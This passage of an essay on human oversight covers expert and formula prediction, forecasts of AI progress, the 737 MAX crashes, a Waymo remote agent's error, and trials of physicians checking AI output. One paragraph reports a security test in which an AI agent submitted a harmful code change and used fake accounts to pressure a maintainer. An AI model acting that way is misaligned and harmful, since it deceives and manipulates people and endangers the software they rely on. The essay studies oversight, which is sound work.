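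Much of the advantage that formulas have over experts comes from consistency. People often reach different conclusions when shown the same case twice, while a formula always gives the same answer. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this inconsistency makes judgements less accurate. He studied 29 clinicians who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements without using the true diagnoses. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

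This is encouraging for imitation learning, which also fits a model to a person's judgements. A policy can end up better than the supervisor who labelled its data. But Goldberg's models would have reproduced the clinicians' systematic errors.

Defenders of clinical judgement reply that many of these comparisons suit formulas. Researchers can only run the comparison where a formula can work, which requires a measurable outcome, a good list of variables, plenty of similar cases and conditions that stay much the same afterwards. Professionals may also be at a disadvantage if they have to work from a prepared list of facts. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of everything visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph,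 but dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way.

These objections are fair, but they don't account for the results of the 63 studies, in which the clinicians mostly had at least as much information as the formula and still did worse. Kahneman and Klein conclude more narrowly that people do much worse than formulas when the cues are weak. They know of no study of this kind in which clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula used. Larrick and Feiler cite early research in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than psychology students, which suggests that years of practice had taught them little about weak cues.

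The need for similar past cases matters most in unfamiliar states, where a formula has nothing to go on. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts, from past habits, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Human supervisors in correction schemes are meant to do something close to spotting the broken leg, but the studies of formulas hardly tested this ability because such exceptions are rare in a typical data set.

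Modern AI systems are less limited than Meehl's formulas because they can read about a new situation before making a prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals each outscored every individual program.

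### Two decades of political forecasts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known long-run record of expert prediction. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected roughly 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. For a typical question, the expert assigned a probability to each of three possible futures, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

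A common way to score probability estimates is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Tetlock also separated calibration from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

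The experts did no better than well-informed newspaper readers or simple rules such as assuming that the present trend would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly so happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failure at long-term political forecasting to the task rather than to the experts. They argue that if the most experienced people cannot beat amateurs, the task is impossible, because history depends on too many accidents. As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

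Some people show lasting skill at forecasting short-range questions. In a later tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers. After each year they put roughly the top 2% into teams and called them superforecasters, and this group mostly stayed ahead in the years that followed. About an hour of training in probability improved ordinary volunteers' scores by roughly 10%. Some of what the experts in Tetlock's earlier study failed to predict may therefore have been predictable. However, most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, and nobody has shown similar skill at predicting politics decades ahead.

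A designer could try to recruit overseers the way Tetlock and Mellers found the best forecasters, by scoring people on hundreds of questions with known answers. But a low-feedback setting has few such questions, so the designer would have to select people on one kind of problem and hope that they are also good at another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, states that superforecasters are rare and that skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

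### Forecasts of AI progress

Predicting AI progress tests judgement about something new, since nobody has experience of systems more capable than today's. Anyone can check many of the predictions within a few years, which is an advantage over most such tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned results that AI systems achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the AI experts had given these results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The AI experts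 had given it a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

General caution about new technology can't explain this, because the same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

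Later forecasts have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who already expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel of experts' views from April and May 2026. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares events with forecasts from several groups, including a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

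| Source | What people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI | Score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
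| Forecasting Research Institute | Longest software task, in skilled-human time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Todd | Year in which AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

The forecasters did best on benchmark scores a year ahead, when they had a recent trend to extend. The largest error, 28 years, was on a question about an unprecedented kind of achievement. The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 nearly came true while the survey was still open.

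Researchers' predicted dates for distant milestones have also been unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Even without knowing the outcome, we can tell from the gap that at least one of the two forecasts must have been badly wrong.

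Feedback seems to help some people more than others. In contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, almost everyone began by underestimating benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that dramatic change is unlikely, and they may have found that habit hard to drop in a field where such change was normal.

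The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published an unusually well-dated series of predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident".

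Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

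Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance sometimes happen, so this surprise alone doesn't prove that the model was bad. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret what they saw. The new forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet. Still, the episode shows that people who work on a question full time, publish their reasoning and grade their own mistakes can grow more confident shortly before a large revision.

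People who are good at predicting AI capabilities may not be good at predicting the consequences. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records earned them by extending technical trends, and that their predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Similarly, the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks. Kahneman and Klein describe this kind of uneven expertise, and a supervisor could have it too. For example, someone who can tell at a glance whether an agent's code will run may be poor at judging how it will affect the company that uses it.

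### Errors that someone could have avoided

Some forecasts fail because nobody could have known the answer, and others because the expert missed an answer that could have been known. These failures look the same in a table of results, but they have different implications for oversight.

One way to separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones is to check whether another person or a rule did better with the same information at the same time. In 63 of the studies Grove reviewed, a formula predicted better than clinicians who had the same facts, so some of the clinicians' errors were avoidable. Tetlock's experts also made avoidable errors on some short-range questions, but many of their long-range errors were probably unavoidable.

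The AI forecasts contain both avoidable errors and errors that came from real uncertainty. Todd, whose own forecasts for mathematics were much too low, says it was an avoidable mistake to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, because it was as large a step as from 10% to 20% on the scale that progress had been following. Some of the forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend at all. The uncertainty arose because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. It did last, so the people who bet on it look wise, but a more cautious rule would now look like the obvious choice if progress had slowed again. A fair test of a forecasting rule has to fix the rule in advance or compare it with people over many questions.

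Labeling a system's action is normally more like making a diagnosis than a long-range forecast. The overseer should judge which action is best given what is known now, and a correct label can still lead to a bad result. If an overseer approves 100 plans and 20 go badly, 15 of them because of events nobody could have foreseen, the overseer's error rate is 5%. Tetlock's long-range results are therefore weak evidence of whether a person can see that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder. The studies of clinicians are more relevant, because trained people had the information available and used it poorly.

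Bad luck also makes it harder to learn. An overseer who is blamed for all 20 failures may become wary of sound plans, and one who hears only about the 80 successes may stop checking.

Some labels depend on the distant future, as when an overseer must decide whether a plan is safe over the next ten years. If no one can predict the outcome, neither better training nor a larger panel will make the labels reliable. It may help to split the plan into short, reversible steps, so that overseers judge only what they can foresee and soon learn whether they were right.

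Overseers of AI systems face a further difficulty because the systems keep changing. Klein's fire commanders could draw on more than ten years of experience because fire behaves as it did ten years ago. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that public models are quickly gaining abilities relevant to AI research, and that these are becoming harder to measure. Someone who has spent two years learning how an AI agent tends to fail may have learned mostly from systems no longer in use. Some of that experience will carry over, but the overseer has no easy way to tell which parts.

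## Accidents and incidents in which automation turned to a person

Airline pilots and remote assistants for driverless cars already do a version of the overseer's job. An automated system works alone until something goes wrong or becomes unclear, and then a person has to decide what to do, often within seconds. When the decision turns out badly, official investigators can usually reconstruct what the person faced and did in far more detail than a forecasting record provides.

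### How Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from just one of the two angle sensors could trigger it.

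The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot enforce its advice. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS acting by mistake. Manufacturers rank each possible fault as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rank brings stricter safety requirements. Boeing ranked this fault as "major", the second-lowest level. The ranking depended on four assumptions, which Boeing applied to all its models and which US guidance allowed:

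- Pilots readily recognise when the system moves the controls by itself, and can override it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- If the controls become heavy, the pilot immediately adjusts the trim (the stabilizer setting that takes the load off the control column) or changes the way the aircraft is flying.
- Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

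The more Boeing could rely on pilots to correct the fault, the fewer safeguards the software needed, but having fewer safeguards made safety depend more on the pilots.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by making the stabilizer in an engineering simulator move as fast and for as long as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. After revising MCAS in 2016 to act at lower speeds, Boeing had pilots reassess the danger and kept the same ranking.

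But the tests reproduced the stabilizer movement without the sensor fault that could cause it. In flight, that fault also sets off a stall warning and makes the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to MCAS regardless of the cause, so the simulator gave none of these other warnings. Pilots had one problem to notice and several clear signs of it, so the test was probably too easy, much like the simulator experiments in which airline pilots handled a stall far better when they expected one.

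### What the crews of 2018 and 2019 faced

Three crews are known to have encountered the fault. In each case the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

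Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous unwanted movement as a "runaway stabilizer". The procedure for this is to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, move two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and adjust the stabilizer by hand. But MCAS acted in bursts, and after each one pilots could think they had just solved the problem. The stall warning was also misleading, because a pilot who acted on it would lower the nose, which was already too low.

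| Flight | Error in the left sensor | Response to the automatic movements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | About 20° | Reversed several, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Reversed more than 20 in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Partly reversed the first, reversed the second, then used the cutout switches | Crashed, 157 dead |

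The first crew did not act immediately either, and noticed what the stabilizer was doing only after several bursts. The captain used the cutout switches, then turned the electric trim back on, and the problem returned almost at once. This unintended test must have made the cause much clearer. The captain switched the trim off again, and the crew flew the rest of the way using the hand wheel.

Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian flight, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had issued an emergency directive nine days after the first crash. In it, the FAA described the symptoms and told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was still set nose-down when they did, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight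 data show two brief uses of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

This crew found the correct action, but too late for it to be enough by itself. Testing only whether they knew which switches to use would have overestimated how well they could supervise MCAS. In terms of the DAgger bound, recovery became harder with every second they took to work out the answer.

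### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau led the inquiry into the second crash and released its final report in December 2022. The NTSB had commented on a draft, mainly about human factors, and published its comments because it thought the final version still gave human factors too little attention. It accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. A month later, the NTSB (2023) released further objections to several of the findings.

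Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that both French and US investigators accused the Ethiopian bureau of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders. Some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had played a greater part than the mistakes in design and certification. An American company built the aircraft and an Ethiopian airline flew it, so investigators from both countries had some national interest in the findings. The US position is harder to dismiss as a defence of Boeing because the French supported it.

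The NTSB's criticism of the crew is compatible with its criticism of Boeing. When the NTSB (2019) announced its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they dealt with the gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed crews would do and what crews did, and did not analyse the pilots' actions. The assumption was wrong whether the Ethiopian crew, in particular, could have saved the aircraft or nobody reasonably could have, though for different reasons. The dispute over whether the crew could have saved it matters more for deciding whether to spend money on training or on redesign.

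### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the warnings a fault would produce, and change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to have other manufacturers do the same, to tell foreign regulators about the problem, and to develop reliable ways of testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it asked for standards, and then a requirement, for cockpit systems that help pilots see which of many warnings to deal with first.

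That last problem had also occurred before the MAX, in 2009, when an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after its speed sensors became blocked. French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the fault or connect it with the right procedure.

The recommendation about testing assumptions bears most directly on AI oversight. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them.

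A company that lets an AI agent act once a person has approved its plan similarly assumes that the person will notice and refuse a bad plan. Testing this assumption by showing a bad plan to an alert reviewer with nothing else to do would repeat Boeing's mistake. A fairer test would include what reviewers usually face alongside such a plan, such as a queue of other requests and several alarms with the same cause.

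### A wrong answer about a school bus

The MAX crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong. A remote assistant for Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had a much simpler task in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 in the morning, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, which in Texas means drivers must stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

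The human agent gave a wrong label, and the machine acted on it. Most licensed drivers could answer the question from a clear picture, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the scene was strange to the agent. The case therefore isn't evidence that people fail in unfamiliar situations.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". The prompt combined two questions, so the reply could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent might have had a poor picture or pressed the wrong button. The remedy depends on the cause, since a second agent would probably have caught a slip but could not have made up for a poor picture. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. Their drivers could see it directly and either misread the situation or ignored the law.

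Consulting a person made the outcome worse in this case, because the car had already stopped where it should. Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars stay in control and can reject an agent's suggestion. For example, a car can wait before following a suggested path round an obstacle if its sensors detect a cyclist about to cross that path. This safeguard against bad advice is much weaker when the car asks for a fact, because a car with good enough evidence to overrule the answer would have little reason to ask. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances that cars will ignore dangerous advice.

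Most of what the public knows about Waymo and school buses concerns the cars' software rather than remote agents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes earlier incidents to a software release from August 2025. With that software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo finished installing a fix in mid-November, about two months before the agent's wrong answer.

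Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator has not yet established their causes, and there is no public count of how many involved a remote agent.

The NTSB's investigation may provide one. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

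### The missing figures on remote agents

In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that makes over 400,000 paid trips a week. The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. An agent usually replies within seconds, then waits for a request from another car. Waymo says it assesses agents on correctness and speed, checks samples of their work, and recertifies them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain.

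That is more feedback than most supervisors in low-feedback settings get, but it covers only mistakes that somebody finds. In Austin, cameras on the bus recorded the car passing it.

Waymo would not reveal how often its cars ask for help, calling the figure a trade secret. The senator's office asked seven companies the same question, and all refused to answer. Waymo did disclose that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that some requests come from cars that could have continued confidently without help. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for the agents without knowing how many requests agents answer and how many of those answers are wrong.

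Other figures make the rate of violations look very low, but they are not an adequate basis for estimating it. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and that schools in Atlanta recorded another six. That makes 25 violations over several months, compared with thousands of encounters a week.

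But those encounters include all the times when a car needed no help, and the violations include those that software caused, so neither can measure how reliable the helpers are. Some incidents may also have gone unreported. When NHTSA (2025) opened its first inquiry, it judged that there had likely been earlier cases because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The error rate depends heavily on which cases are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose cars send 100,000 requests in a month and resolve 90,000 of them without help. Agents answer the other 10,000 and get 50 wrong, so the error rate is 0.05% of requests but 0.5% of answers. If 500 of the answers concerned school buses, and 25 of the 50 mistakes were among them, the agents would be wrong about school buses 5% of the time, a hundred times the rate a company could truthfully report for all requests.

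### A crew with no procedure to follow

People sometimes do much better than anyone could reasonably expect. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, broke apart at 37,000 feet. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which moved every control surface the pilots used for steering. The designers had thought the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure for it existed. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance experts, who could not help either.

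Captain Alfred Haynes and his crew found that they still had some control over the aircraft through its two remaining engines. More power on one side turned it, and more power on both sides raised the nose. The aircraft also kept slowly climbing and diving, and they could dampen this cycle only by changing the power well in advance. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward and worked the throttles. After 44 minutes they reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, far too fast and descending steeply. A wing tip struck the ground and the aircraft broke up, but 184 people survived.

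Several things made this problem easier to work on than the one the MAX crews faced. The hydraulic gauges read zero, so the crew soon knew what they had lost, and the fault did not come and go. They had enough height and time to experiment. Each change of power had a visible effect after a delay, so they could learn how the aircraft now behaved while flying it. Four experienced people were in the cockpit. United had trained its crews to pool what they knew instead of leaving everything to the captain, and Haynes later gave that training much of the credit.

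The situation may also have been less new to Fitch, who worked the throttles, than to the others. By most accounts, he had studied the 1985 crash of Japan Airlines Flight 123, in which the plane also lost its hydraulics, and had tried steering with the engines in a simulator, which no airline trained anybody to do.

The NTSB's 1990 report on the accident makes it hard to treat the flight as a standard for other crews. Investigators asked other DC-10 pilots to try the same landing in a simulator, and found that reaching a chosen point on the runway at a chosen speed was largely a matter of chance. They concluded that nobody could usefully train for such a landing, and that the crew's performance had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". Daylight, fair weather and a well-prepared rescue operation also contributed a good deal to the number of survivors.

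The Japan Airlines crew had tried to steer with the engines too. They kept their Boeing 747 in the air for about half an hour, but it had also lost most of its tail fin, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. In 2003, after a missile hit a cargo Airbus over Baghdad, its crew of three landed it safely using only the engines for control. The damage and the crews differed across the three aircraft, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how often pilots in general can improvise control.

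Designers can still learn from United 232 that a supervisor facing an unprecedented problem is more likely to succeed with time to think, steps that can be reversed, a system that responds visibly, and colleagues who know different things. Many decisions about AI agents could at least allow that time, because software can often wait. A person who remotely assists a self-driving car and has only a few seconds to respond has almost none of these advantages.

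### Which cases leave a record

The MAX investigations covered a Lion Air flight that landed, and the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. The captain of the earlier flight told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's summary of that conversation does not include the automatic movements of the stabilizer. Without the crash, outside investigators would probably never have examined what the earlier crew did, and nobody would have counted it as a success.

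Two of the three crews known to have met the fault lost their aircraft, but this does not show that two crews in three would fail, because others might have dealt with something similar and reported only a faulty display. Accident reports of two crashes could look exactly the same whether a fault had forced 1,000 crews to act, a failure rate of 0.2%, or only four, a rate of 50%.

One accident can nevertheless disprove an assumption. Boeing's assessment relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, and the flight recorders showed that three crews did not. The recorders also showed the order of the warnings and the length of each delay, details that engineers need in order to change a design. Engineers could not have learned from a success rate that the simulator had left out the stall warning.

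Harmful approvals can also be missing from the record. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted a harmful change to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the change. The reviewer succeeded against an unusual opponent, but the decision was fairly familiar, since people who run public software projects often refuse code from strangers. The institute had reason to investigate because the agent was part of its own test. If a reviewer elsewhere accepts a subtler change, there may be no incident to investigate until someone notices the damage, and perhaps not even then.

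Logs of every decision would include both the people who coped and the people who were fooled. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an agent. Independent reviewers could estimate how often agents are wrong by checking a random sample of all their answers against the recorded video. If the reviewers also noted how unusual each scene was for the agent who answered, they could test whether unfamiliarity makes the answers worse.

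## Trials of people checking the output of AI systems

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its remote agents give wrong answers. In an experiment, researchers know every right answer and decide when the AI system will be wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch. They have run such trials with physicians, programmers, chess grandmasters and scientists.

A person can approve a wrong answer because of inattention, deference, missing knowledge or a situation that is new to everyone. Suppose a computer marks a chest scan as normal when it shows a tumour. One radiologist hardly looks at the scan. Another sees the tumour but assumes the computer is right. A dentist who has to check the scan can't read it, although a radiologist could. If the scan comes from a new kind of machine that nobody has learned to read, a radiologist can't read it either. A remedy for one of these problems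 may do nothing for the others, as more rest might help the first radiologist but not the dentist.

Few trials include all the comparisons needed to tell these causes apart. The answers people give before they see the AI's output show what they knew on their own. The time they take gives some idea of how hard they tried, and specialists' scores show whether anybody has the necessary knowledge.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, whether from inattention or deference. The idea came from research on aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI in medicine, says language models could plausibly make the bias worse, because fluent and assured text can seem more reliable than it is. None of the studies in the review tested this directly.

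### Physicians with a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system malfunctioning. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual display, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

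The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they got worse in steps. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also combined sound and picture from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The physicians received no feedback on their answers.

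With the AI's help, the physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the second and third blocks, their average was higher than the AI's 60% and 50%, so they caught some of its errors. But the AI alone was more accurate than the aided physicians in the first block, and unaided physicians were more accurate in the other three.

After working through ten cases in which the AI was wrong every time, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

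Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half had to classify the recording first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers have proposed this second arrangement as a way to reduce automation bias, because it makes people think for themselves. In the last block, however, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, luck could account for much of that gap, but there was no sign of the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

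The group that answered first also provides the clearest evidence of the cause. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become much harder and the physicians had not stopped listening. The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it lost accuracy by deferring to it. The trial can't distinguish deference from inattention in the other group, whose members never gave an independent answer.

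Physicians made some mistakes before they saw the AI's recommendation, so deference doesn't explain those. They probably reflect limited skill at this task, since only about one participant in six had worked with digital heart recordings before. But the heart sounds were ordinary, and the unfamiliar part of the situation was the AI's behaviour.

### Why sensible people defer

At the start of the experiment, deferring to the AI was reasonable. A physician who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should expect it to be right in about 86% of their disagreements, if their mistakes are independent. But if the AI's true accuracy is 60%, it is right in only 27% of disagreements, and the physician should usually overrule it.

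Without feedback, however, the physician cannot see the AI's accuracy falling, only that disagreements are becoming more common. In this example, the physician would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten, five of the ten after that and eight of the last ten. The increase could mean that the AI is failing or that the physician is making more mistakes than usual.

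Many of the physicians seem to have doubted their own judgement rather than the AI's. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output were less confident in those answers by the third block, although the answers were about as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% caused this self-doubt. With confidence falling in this way, a correction scheme that kept only confident labels would have discarded more and more correct ones as the AI got worse.

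A hospital could have spotted the failure more easily than any one physician by counting how often its staff disagreed with the AI each week. A sudden rise among dozens of people would be hard to explain as individuals having bad days. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this kind of monitoring.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. Experience made no clear difference to the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last block combined two faults, so it is unclear which fault caused the result there. Real malfunctions may be partial or intermittent, which would make them harder to notice than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. However, a physician at work would also have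 more cases to learn from and a patient to examine.

### Errors scattered among good advice

An AI system can also make occasional mistakes while working normally. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

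Experience therefore helped a good deal, as it did for the chess players who had to look past a familiar move. But the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong, even though they were working in their own field on a familiar kind of image.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether training in AI could protect physicians from being misled by a language model's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

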